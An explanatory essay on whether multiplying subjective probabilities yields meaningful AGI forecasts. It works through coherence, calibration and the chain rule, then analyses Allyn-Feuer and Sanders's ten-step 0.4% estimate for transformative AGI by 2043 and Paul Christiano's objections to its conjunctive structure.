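# Forecasting AGI dates by multiplying subjective probabilities: are the results meaningful?

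## What does it mean to forecast AGI by multiplying probabilities?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work, not just at a single task such as chess or translation. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, and their forecasts of when it will arrive range from the next few years to the next century.

A few forecasters use decomposition, which means they list events that must all happen before AGI can arrive, judge the probability of each, and multiply those probabilities together. Most others survey experts, read prediction markets or extrapolate trends in computing power. In the best-known decomposition, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or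 less.

Those ten numbers are opinions, not measurements, so it helps to first explain what such numbers could mean.

### Probability for something that happens once

The most familiar probabilities are frequencies. An insurer can count houses and find that three in a thousand burn down each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the simplest version of the frequency view, in which a probability is the share of some group (the "reference class") that has the feature in question. This definition works well for houses but badly for a coin tossed only once, because the share of heads is then either 0 or 1 however the coin is weighted. It works no better for other one-time events, such as the 2020 US presidential election or the arrival of AGI.

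A forecaster can always find a group to count, but the choice of group determines the answer. The encyclopedia's author points out that he belongs to a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that he has a 50% chance of being under seven feet. Someone who wants a frequency for AGI could count earlier inventions or earlier predictions about AI, and would have to use judgement to choose between them.

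A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something. One way to measure it is to offer a forecaster a choice of two tickets. One pays £100 if AGI arrives by 2043. The other pays £100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red. If she prefers the AGI ticket, her probability for AGI by 2043 is above 10%. We can find her probability by changing the number of red balls until she no longer cares which ticket she gets. If that happens at four, her probability is 4%. Decision analysts call the urn a reference lottery.

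Subjective probabilities can also be compared to coin tosses. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading an estimate of "between 25% and 50%" as a claim that the event is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. A 0.4% chance is roughly the chance of eight heads in a row (1 in 256).

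An older test defines your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens, so 4p for a £1 bet means 4%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with this definition. People may refuse to bet at all, or may name one price for buying and another for selling. The event may also change what the winnings are worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a British man placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, which would have made the money worthless. Bets on AGI have a milder version of this problem, since nobody knows what £100 would buy once machines do nearly all the work. The urn test partly shares it.

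People may also struggle to distinguish between similar degrees of belief. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes an exercise in which people on O'Hagan's training courses imagined driving a taxi customer to Heathrow, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. Some named a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others named a time they were "almost sure" of beating. The initial answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small sample, as O'Hagan admits, but people seem to have thought "very likely" and attached whichever figure the question mentioned.

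### The rule for "and"

To multiply beliefs properly a forecaster needs one more idea, conditional probability: the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. For three events the rule, which mathematicians call the chain rule, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The left-hand side is the joint probability, the chance that all three happen.

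Suppose Maria has to reach a wedding by noon. Her first train runs on time with probability 0.8. If it does, she catches her connection with probability 0.9. If both go well, she finds a taxi with probability 0.75. The probability that all three go well is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54. Counting outcomes over 1,000 such mornings shows why we multiply. The first train is on time on 800 of them, Maria makes the connection on 720 of those, and she finds a taxi on 540 of those.

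The word "given" matters because replacing a conditional probability with an overall one makes the product wrong. Suppose Maria still has a 20% chance of making the connection when the first train is late, because the second train is sometimes late too. Her overall chance of making it is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A forecaster who mistakenly uses 0.76 instead of 0.9 as the second of the three factors gets about 0.46, which is eight percentage points too low.

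The proof starts from the standard definition of P(B given A), which is P(A and B) divided by P(A) when P(A) is above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the two-event rule. Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step with C gives the three-event rule. The same step can be repeated to reach ten events.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain why a person's opinions should obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 30% to AGI by 2043 and 80% to no AGI by 2043 should be willing to pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if AGI arrives by then, and 80p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost £1.10 and together pay exactly £1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 10p. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A bettor can build one against a person if and only if that person's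 degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Beliefs that obey the laws are called coherent.

So there is no point in criticizing a forecast like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's for multiplying. But the theorem doesn't supply the probabilities to multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the axioms of probability fix further probabilities once a person has some to start from, but they don't fix the starting ones, apart from the trivial 0 and 1.

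This kind of forecast can go wrong in the choice of events. Maria's 54% is the chance that three particular things all happen. It is also her chance of reaching the wedding on time only if she has no other way to get there and nothing else can hold her up. If her brother might drive her, her real chance could be higher. The forecast can also go wrong in the numbers, because each must be the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people regularly get this wrong. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches a very low probability by listing many stages and giving each a moderate probability.

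### Scoring a forecaster

Coherence is a weak requirement. A person can assign probability 0.999 to the claim that this sentence rules the universe and arrange all her other beliefs to fit, without being vulnerable to a Dutch book. She lacks what the encyclopedia calls an "analogue of truth", some way to check her probabilities against the world.

Calibration is one candidate. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Many people are poorly calibrated. O'Hagan describes studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value of some quantity, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did. He cautions that researchers may pick quantities with surprising values, which would make even sensible ranges look too narrow.

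The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who believes rain is 70% likely minimizes the score she expects by saying 70%. Her expected score is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%.

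A forecaster can be better calibrated than another but have a worse Brier score. Over ten days, it rains on five. Ann gives a 50% chance of rain every day, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben says 80% on the wet days and 20% on the dry ones. He is poorly calibrated, because it rained every time he said 80% and never when he said 20%. But his Brier score is better, at 0.04, and his forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some authors think calibration is a poor measure of degrees of belief for this sort of reason.

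Both measures need a series of forecasts, because a single outcome barely distinguishes between two forecasters who both gave very low odds. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AGI by the end of 2043 a 0.4% chance and another gives it 4%, ten times as much. If it doesn't arrive by then, their Brier scores are 0.000016 and 0.0016, both nearly perfect. If it does, their scores are 0.99 and 0.92, both very poor.

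### Which AGI?

Forecasters have to define what would count as AGI arriving before they can build a forecast or anyone can score it. Under a loose definition, AGI is a system that matches human experts in some fields. Under a strict one, it is a system that does nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost. Any system that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one, so strict AGI can't be more probable than loose AGI by any given date, and it could easily be far less probable. Many people would say that loose AGI has already arrived.

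The definition also determines which steps belong in the product. "Nearly all valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, so the product needs a step for capable robots. "At human cost" adds a step for the price of chips and electricity. A forecaster who uses the loose definition can leave out both steps. Two people might agree about every technical fact and still publish 90% and 5% because they were forecasting different events.

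*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes three moments that people confuse: when a capable system first exists, when organisations use it widely, and when it affects productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

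The review also reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two targets. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", which the review takes to require deployment as well as capability. Changing the target therefore moved the date by 69 years, and the review adds that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues are also inconsistent about what high-level machine intelligence means. They describe it in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as systems that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person, which is much easier.

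### Three senses of "meaningful"

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster thinks), quality (it matches the weather) and value (it helps somebody make a better decision). Much the same distinction applies to AGI forecasts, but consistency requires more when a forecaster builds her answer from ten parts. The answer has to match what she thinks, and the parts also have to fit together.

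A forecast can therefore be meaningful as a coherent statement of belief, but a forecaster can be incoherent without noticing. Suppose she multiplies her ten numbers and gets 0.4%, but when offered the two tickets from earlier, with a single red ball in the urn, she takes the AGI ticket. Her choice implies that her holistic estimate, the probability she gives to the whole question directly, is above 1%. The two estimates conflict, so she has to revise either the ten numbers or the holistic estimate, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which.

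A forecast can be meaningful because it is accurate. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, as the universe-ruling sentence shows, but the two are connected. The man who gives 30% to AGI by 2043 and 80% to no AGI by then has squared errors that add up to 0.13 if AGI fails to arrive and 1.13 if it does arrive. If he had said 25% and 75%, they would add up to 0.125 or 1.125, which is slightly better in either case. An incoherent forecaster may still be fairly accurate, but the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

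A forecast can also be meaningful because it is useful. Accuracy doesn't guarantee usefulness and isn't always necessary for it. A government that would take the same precautions at 0.4% as at 20% gains little from learning which is right. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that an official can learn almost nothing from a bare 20% about whether any particular policy would change it. Wilson and colleagues want every such number to come with a description of the evidence behind it and the strength of that evidence, so that decision-makers can choose between acting now and gathering more data.

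A forecast can show people where they disagree, even when nobody can yet check its accuracy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that much of the value of current AGI forecasting may lie in "clarifying the assumptions and commitments that divide" the field. Maria's case shows how multiplying probabilities can help with that. Her brother thinks she has a 7% chance of reaching the wedding by her route, and she thinks it's 54%. They can't tell from those two totals why they disagree. But if both write down the probability of each step, they may find that they agree about the trains and that he gives the taxi 0.1 where she gives it 0.75, so they know to ring the taxi firm.

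## How does the best-known decomposition reach 0.4%?

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, launched an essay contest to challenge its own views on AI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked entrants for the probability that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. Open Philanthropy reported that the judges' existing estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries.

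In one of these entries, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that even the lowest of the judges' figures was far too high. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had written his doctorate on semiconductor physics and done well in forecasting contests.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took their definition of transformative AGI from the contest and made it more exact in two ways. They set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover a share of the cost of training and of any robot body. This threshold is easier to meet than the pay of most workers would be, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less. They also took "developed" to mean deployed at scale, which is harder to achieve. A machine as intelligent as a person that wrote best-sellers and advised governments would not count if it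 cost too much to run. If the judges were thinking of a system that merely exists, the definition may explain some of the gap between 0.4% and their 10%.

### The ten events

Each probability below is conditional on the events above it, and the running product is the chance that everything down to that row happens.

| Event by 2043 | Probability | Running product | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
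| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Judgement |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Judgement |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | A model with guessed inputs |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | Judgement, helped by a cost estimate |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | A model with guessed inputs |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Judgement |
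| AI-caused delay doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% | Judgement |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% | Other people's forecasts, adjusted |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% | Base rates and forecasts, adjusted |
| Depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% | A base rate, halved by judgement |

The first five events account for most of the reduction, multiplying to 1.1%. The other five, which include avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and regulation, multiply to about 38% and bring the total down to 0.4%. A reader who treated those five as certain would still get only 1.1%.

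The 60% for algorithms is based on how AI had done on easier problems by 2023. The OpenWorm project had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons and still couldn't make it crawl or eat. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but seven years later job postings for radiologists were rising. Car companies had repeatedly missed their own dates for self-driving cars. But researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, within about a decade of starting to train networks on graphics chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders weigh these examples and choose 60%, adding that the failures make anything like 80% hard to justify. No calculation connects the examples to the number, so someone else could read the same history and choose 50% or 75%.

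The second number is the 40% chance the authors give to developers finding a way to train an AGI quickly enough, and they say even that may be too high. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving its technique each time, can't finish any sooner than a human chef. People need 20 to 30 years of this kind of learning to do skilled work, and the authors don't expect hardware for human-scale AGI until shortly before 2043, so an AGI that learned at human speed would miss the deadline. Developers might avoid this delay with realistic simulations, large collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies that practise in parallel and pool what they learn.

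### Taking the 16% apart

The third event has the lowest probability and the most elaborate derivation. The derivation starts from the amount of computing the human brain does, measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had earlier put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or 10¹⁶ with a margin for error. She counted roughly one operation each time a synapse fires, about once a second for each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this by a factor of 100,000. A factor of 1,000 comes from an experiment in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single real neuron. The remaining factor of 100 comes from how often a neuron can fire, which is about 100 times a second. They argue that a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire, so all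 100 opportunities should count. This gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS.

They assume that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS and rents for $2.50 an hour at large scale. At that price, a brain's worth of computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour and leave some money for training and robots, the cost would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude.

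Better hardware can supply some of this. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year. At that rate, it would be about 38 times better after 15 years, leaving five years to manufacture the result. The authors give a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold, 6% to a thousandfold, 2% to ten-thousandfold or more, and 2% to none. They consider a replacement for the silicon transistor very unlikely, and get a probability of 0.3% by multiplying three estimates. They give a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that industry can then scale it up.

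The rest has to come from AGI needing less computing than a brain. They admit that they don't know how much computing AGI will need, so they divide the possibilities into ten bins, from 1/100,000 of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more, and give each bin 10%.

They then combine the two sets of odds in a grid. If chips improve tenfold, an AGI costs less than $25 an hour only if its computing needs fall in the lowest bin. This case contributes 50% × 10% = 5%. A hundredfold improvement makes the two lowest bins cheap enough and contributes 40% × 20% = 8%. The thousandfold and ten-thousandfold cases add 1.8% and 0.8%. The total is 15.6%, which rounds to 16%.

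The 16% total depends on whether a cost of exactly $25 an hour counts as affordable. In each of those four cases, the next bin up costs exactly that on the paper's own figures. For example, an AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOPS would cost $25 an hour on chips that deliver 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS for each dollar an hour. Counting those bins as affordable would raise the total to about 25% and the final answer from 0.40% to 0.63%. The higher total also better fits the paper's description of its calculation, in which costs must fall by "5 or more orders of magnitude".

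The 16% can also be roughly reconstructed from the paper's summary, although the authors used a different method. According to the summary, hardware is about five orders of magnitude short of the brain and will gain at most about two, so AGI would have to need at least three orders less computing than a brain. There is also an 80% chance, by the summary's estimate, that AGI's needs are within four orders of the brain's in either direction. A normal (bell-shaped) curve matching this range has a standard deviation of 4/1.28, or about 3.1 orders. Three orders below the brain is 0.96 standard deviations below the middle, and about 17% of the curve lies below that point.

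The close match is partly luck. The reconstruction assumes the full hundredfold gain in hardware, while the paper gives only a 48% chance of a gain at least that large. The reconstruction also makes extreme efficiency less likely than the paper's ten equal bins do, and the two differences roughly cancel. The same bell curve combined with the paper's hardware odds gives 14%. This step therefore ranges from 14% to 25%, depending on which of two reasonable methods is applied to the same beliefs and whether $25 counts as "under $25".

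The estimate of the brain's computing power matters much more. On Cotra's higher figure of 10¹⁶ FLOPS, a brain's worth of computing already cost $25 an hour on 2023 chips. If we move the whole grid down by five orders of magnitude to match, the 16% becomes about 66%. This raises the final answer to only about 1.6%, or somewhat more if we also account for AGI needing fewer chips and less electricity.

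### Robots, chips and power

The case for requiring robots is that most work is physical or pays less than $25 an hour, so an AGI confined to data centres would replace few workers at that price. At $10 an hour, a robot that lasts 20,000 hours can cost up to $200,000. That looked achievable in 2023, when Boston Dynamics was selling its much simpler robot Spot for $75,000 and Tesla had said its humanoid might cost as little as $20,000. Making enough robots is harder, because doing a tenth of the world's work might take 40 million new ones a year. The paper gives this step a probability of 60% and invites readers who think robots are unnecessary to enter 100% instead, which by itself raises the final estimate to 0.67%.

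The 46% for chips and power is an average over seven scenarios, which the authors treat as equally likely. The scenarios range from AGI needing fewer than 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and less than one large power station to it needing over a billion wafers and more than 10,000 power stations. For each scenario, they guess the chance that industry could supply both. In the middle one, for example, they give a 50% chance to making 10 million wafers and a 67% chance to building 100 power stations, which multiply to 34%.

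This step also shows why conditional probability matters. Averaged separately over the seven scenarios, the probability is 51% for wafers and 57% for power, and multiplying those averages gives only 29%. But an AGI that needs few wafers also needs little power, so the two conditions tend to be met or missed together. The paper's estimate of 46% accounts for this common cause by multiplying within each scenario first and averaging afterwards.

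### Five ways to be derailed

The remaining events must not happen if transformative AGI is to arrive by 2043. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" expects that if AGI meets that deadline, it will probably do so in the last few years, so even a short delay could cause a miss. The paper says that people who expect AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of these risks.

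To estimate the risk of war, they collected forecasts from prediction markets, expert polls and forecasting groups. Six superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, had given a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 36% over 15 years. They themselves were inclined towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on a 40% chance of severe war because a country that saw a rival close to AGI might attack. They then gave such a war a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline. Multiplying 40% by 75% gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI, and therefore a 70% chance that it doesn't.

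The pandemic figure starts from research that puts the risk of another pandemic like the 1918 flu at about 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years. The paper reduces this to a 5% chance of a delay past 2043, because a pandemic might come too late to matter, or vaccines might stop it. It adds another 5% for engineered viruses, which leaves about a 90% chance (95% × 95%) of avoiding both kinds of delay. For depressions, it counts only the Great Depression as having slowed technology in roughly 200 years of American history, which implies a 10% chance over 20 years. It assumes half of such depressions would delay AGI enough to matter.

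"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives no calculation for the chances that regulation or AI-caused delay will derail AGI. AI-caused delay would happen if early AGIs slowed development themselves or advised people to. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that governments have held back human cloning and nuclear power, and "guess" a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation and a 90% chance of avoiding it by AI-caused delay.

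### What disagreement has to look like

The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 58%, so ten events that each had a 58% chance would produce the same 0.4%. A product of 3% would require a geometric mean of 70%. A product of 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, would require 79%, and a product of 50% would require 93%.

So it isn't enough to be slightly more optimistic about every step, or much more optimistic about one or two. In the paper's own experiments, making both software events and all five derailment events certain to go well gives only 4.4%. To get past 10%, the paper doubles all five technical probabilities (up to a maximum of 100%) and assumes that neither people nor AGIs choose to slow down. This gives about 14%, under assumptions the paper calls extreme.

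The smallest factor, 16%, also sets a ceiling on the result, since the chance that ten things all happen can't be higher than the chance that any one of them does. To reach even 10%, someone who accepts the 16% would need a geometric mean of 95% across the other nine factors. A forecaster whose overall estimate is 45% would have to reject the 16%.

The paper concludes that most of the judges' range is "essentially unsupportable within this framework". A judge could accept that conclusion and decide that the framework is flawed.

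### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They name the same two mistakes that could spoil Maria's forecast: ignoring alternative paths to the outcome, and using overall probabilities where conditional ones belong. They suspect that the election forecaster Nate Silver made the second mistake when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination.

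They say they made neither mistake. On alternative paths, they reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm or design. They admit to one narrow assumption, that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips, and defend it over many pages. Critics dispute whether robots and the other steps are necessary.

They say that several of their numbers would be very different without the conditions. They expect a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's does, which makes some steps more likely, and to face more regulation and more risk of war, which makes others less likely. They show this kind of adjustment for the 46% and the 40% chance of war, but it is harder to check for numbers like the 70% for regulation, where they give only the result.

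They also test the method on 2100. They raise algorithms to 85%, cheap running costs to 75%, and chips and power to 99%, and they drop the requirement for faster learning, since there would be decades to train an AGI at human speed. The product is 41%. They take this as evidence that the method can produce high numbers and that the 2043 figure is so low because of the tight deadline. The result does show that the method doesn't force a tiny answer. But the nine remaining numbers have a geometric mean of 91%, so the 41% is only as well supported as those high probabilities.

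The authors also wanted the decomposition to be useful to people who reject their numbers. They hoped it might be "a bridge, or a piece of a bridge" between camps that mostly talk past each other, and they published a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. They suggest setting any unnecessary step to 100% and adding any step the authors missed. If several steps would succeed or fail together, they suggest keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. A reader who thought this about the five technical steps would keep the 16% and set the other four to 100%. Her overall estimate would be 6%, about 15 times theirs, even if she agreed with their probability for each step on its own.

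## Must every listed step happen?

Multiplying ten probabilities gives the chance of AGI only if AGI requires all ten events and nothing else. If AGI could happen without one of them, the product will be too low, even if every probability is right.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe their ten events as necessary steps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, disputed this in an online exchange with Sanders in 2023. He thought several of the numbers were much too low, but he objected even more to the structure, which he called "unnecessarily conjunctive". A conjunctive argument joins its parts with "and", so it fails if any part fails.

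### What is the 60% a probability of?

Christiano began by asking what the first number, the 60% for inventing the algorithms, meant. It could be the chance that by 2043 somebody knows how to build AGI given unlimited computing power, or given an amount they could plausibly get. Sanders said he meant something like the second. He saw a 40% chance that nobody would have algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute".

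But time and computing power have their own steps further down the list. If a slow or expensive algorithm counts as a failure at the first step, the forecaster has already lowered AGI's probability for slowness and expense before she reaches the 40% for fast learning and the 16% for low running costs. If it counts as a success, Christiano thought 60% was hard to defend. He guessed that the methods of 2013 could have done more or less anything AI did in 2023, given far more computing power and some fiddling. On that view, AI's past failures are weak evidence about algorithms, because nobody has seen how hard the problems are when computing power is plentiful.

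Another commenter gave estimates for an extreme case in which developers could train a system with 10⁵⁰ operations, which no physically possible chips could supply. He gave a 50% chance that the algorithms of 2013 would then produce AGI, and 80% for those of 2023. Sanders gave such a system a 0.0% chance of working first time, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Their estimates differ enormously, but both are for the same event.

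A product of probabilities can be correct even when the steps overlap. An AGI that runs for under $25 an hour must have an algorithm, so the third event can't happen without the first. Suppose a forecaster gives the algorithms a 60% chance and cheap AGI a 12% chance. The probability of cheap AGI given the algorithms is then 12/60, or 20%, and multiplying 60% by 20% gives 12% again. She goes wrong only if she multiplies by 12% instead, which counts some of the difficulty twice and gives 7.2%. To avoid this mistake, she has to know exactly what her 60% covers.

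Forecasters can also count the same evidence in several steps. The paper cites the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that the algorithms will arrive in time, and Sanders cited it again as a reason to expect slow learning. Christiano replied that the paper's estimates of computing power already explained the slow progress. They implied less than a 15% chance that anyone could match a human brain by 2043 using 10¹⁷ FLOPS. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, matching a human driver with 10¹⁶ FLOPS should be about as hard, and he thought the cars of 2023 were using about 10¹⁴. Someone who believed those figures would expect the cars to fail however good the algorithms were, so their failure is only weak evidence against the algorithms.

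Sanders called this an "excellent argument", though he resisted it. He pointed out that the cars still did worse than people in snow, in crowded car parks and on unmapped routes. He also applied the paper's method to driving. If driving takes 1% of a brain and the uncertainty is as wide as it is for AGI, 10¹⁴ FLOPS is at the bottom of the range, so success at that level would be surprising but not shocking. He conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer should have spent some pages on how quickly AGI's need for computing power would fall.

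### Steps that make up for each other

A developer with a better algorithm needs fewer chips, and Christiano thought much of the list involved similar trade-offs. How good the robots have to be depends on the AI that controls them. A very powerful AI might manage with existing robot bodies, a human-level one would need cheap humanlike bodies, and a weak one would need bodies far better than ours. If strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, asking whether each area reaches a fixed standard is the wrong test.

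To illustrate this he compared the forecast to five quantities that each follow a bell curve. Imagine a student who sits five exams. On each she is equally likely to score above or below the average, and her results are independent. If she has to beat the average on every paper, her chance of passing is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%.

If a student only has to beat the average on her total across five papers, her chance is 1/2, because her total is as likely to be above its average as below. If she scores 20 marks above average on one paper and 3 below on each of the other four, she passes on the total by eight marks, but she would fail a test that required her to beat the average on all five.

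Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer made no such mistake, because they multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that conditional probabilities don't help here, and he was right about his example. The student's results are independent, so her chance of beating the average on the third paper is still a half after she has done well on the first two. The 1/32 is the correct probability that she beats the average on all five papers, but it's the wrong probability to calculate if the examiners only look at the total.

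The example may not match the paper closely, because the paper lets some factors make up for others. In the grid behind its 16% for running costs, better hardware can compensate for an AGI that needs more computing. Christiano first wrote that the paper left out the chance of algorithms much better than the brain, but later added that this criticism was unfair. He also said the chip forecast should depend on how good the algorithms were. Sanders replied that he agreed "100%" and that the paper already averaged over a wide range of computing needs.

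The ten-step forecast allows trade-offs within the steps for running costs and chips, but much less between steps. An unusually good algorithm might learn from fewer examples, cost less to run and compensate for a robot's clumsiness. Multiplying the ten probabilities reflects this only if the forecaster raises each later probability to account for the possibility that the algorithm is that good.

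Trade-offs don't guarantee a high probability either. Suppose the examiners want a score one standard deviation above the average, which about 16% of students reach on any one paper. The chance of reaching it on all five papers is about 0.01%, and the chance of averaging it across the five is about 1.3%. The second figure is still low because good and bad papers tend to cancel out. Someone who accepted all of Christiano's points about trade-offs could therefore still think AGI by 2043 unlikely because the standard is so high. But in this example, multiplying the chances for each paper would make the required average look more than a hundred times less likely than it is.

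### How much the definition decides

Sanders relied heavily on the contest's demanding definition of AGI. He said he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as a person, or for AI that more than doubled the world economy. He also expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the following decades.

The definition settles some arguments about which steps are necessary. One commenter thought robots hardly mattered, since an AGI could hire people to do its physical work. Sanders agreed that such an AGI could have great influence, but he didn't think hiring someone to do a job counted as doing it. He thought it would be silly to announce that machines had automated all human work if an AGI had replaced only the chief executive and everyone else still had to go to work. He added that even a human-level AGI would struggle with the robot bodies of 2023. Plenty of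 people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, but almost no company was paying them to, which suggested to him that the bodies weren't good enough.

Another commenter read the contest differently. The organizers wrote in the rules that they were really interested in the threat AI might pose to humanity's existence, and a dangerous AGI doesn't have to be cheap to run or have a robot body. Removing the steps for running costs and robots, while keeping the other numbers, raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 4%. Also removing the step for chips and power raises it to about 9%.

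Christiano partly accepted the point about definitions. He disliked the contest's definition of AGI and preferred to ask when AI would have a given economic impact, because a machine can transform the economy without being able to do every job. He wrote that an AI looking at humans could list tasks that people will never do well, but it would be wrong to conclude that human economies can't grow. His argument is a good reason to ask a different question, but it doesn't show that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the contest's question badly.

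Even under the strict definition, a step may be necessary in some futures and unnecessary in others. Christiano asked why AGI would have to learn faster than people, since people pick up most physical skills within ten years and the forecast covered twenty. Sanders agreed that learning speed wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but said an AGI developed in 2038 would have only a few years to learn almost every job. Christiano thought running 10,000 copies in parallel would easily make learning ten times faster. Sanders doubted this for jobs that depend on slow or costly real-world experience, and struggled to imagine how an AI would become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. The 40% probability for this step therefore depends on when the algorithms arrive, which the list doesn't specify.

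### Delays

Christiano couldn't see why anyone would multiply by the last five factors, which are the probabilities of avoiding derailment by war, regulation and so on. A war in Taiwan would delay AGI rather than make it impossible, and AGI that is a few years late may still arrive before 2043. He concluded that the 70% for war was just an adjustment for one thing that lengthens timelines, not the probability of a separate event.

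Suppose that without a war AGI would arrive in either 2030 or 2042, with equal probability, and that there is a 30% chance of a war that delays it by five years.

| | No war (70%) | War (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would have come in 2030 (50%) | Arrives 2030 | Arrives 2035 |
| AGI would have come in 2042 (50%) | Arrives 2042 | Arrives 2047, too late |

AGI misses the 2043 deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in 2042 (50%) and there is a war (30%). The chance of both is 50% × 30% = 15%, so the probability of AGI by 2043 is 85%. A forecaster who treated peace as a necessary step would multiply by 70% and underestimate the probability.

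Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't done this. Their figures were the chances that wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay AGI past 2043. They expected most such events not to, so they multiplied their 40% for a severe war by 75%. In the example above, the same method would multiply 30% by 50% to get a 15% chance of delay, and correctly enter 85% in the list.

Sanders also explained the order of the steps, after another commenter complained that the paper sometimes seemed to assume AGI already existed when a war or pandemic struck. The probabilities of the first five events give the chance of developing transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance that nothing derails it in a world that would otherwise have developed it. When Christiano suggested that the early numbers must mean something like "given that nothing weird happens", Sanders answered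 "Bingo" and admitted that the paper hadn't spelled this out.

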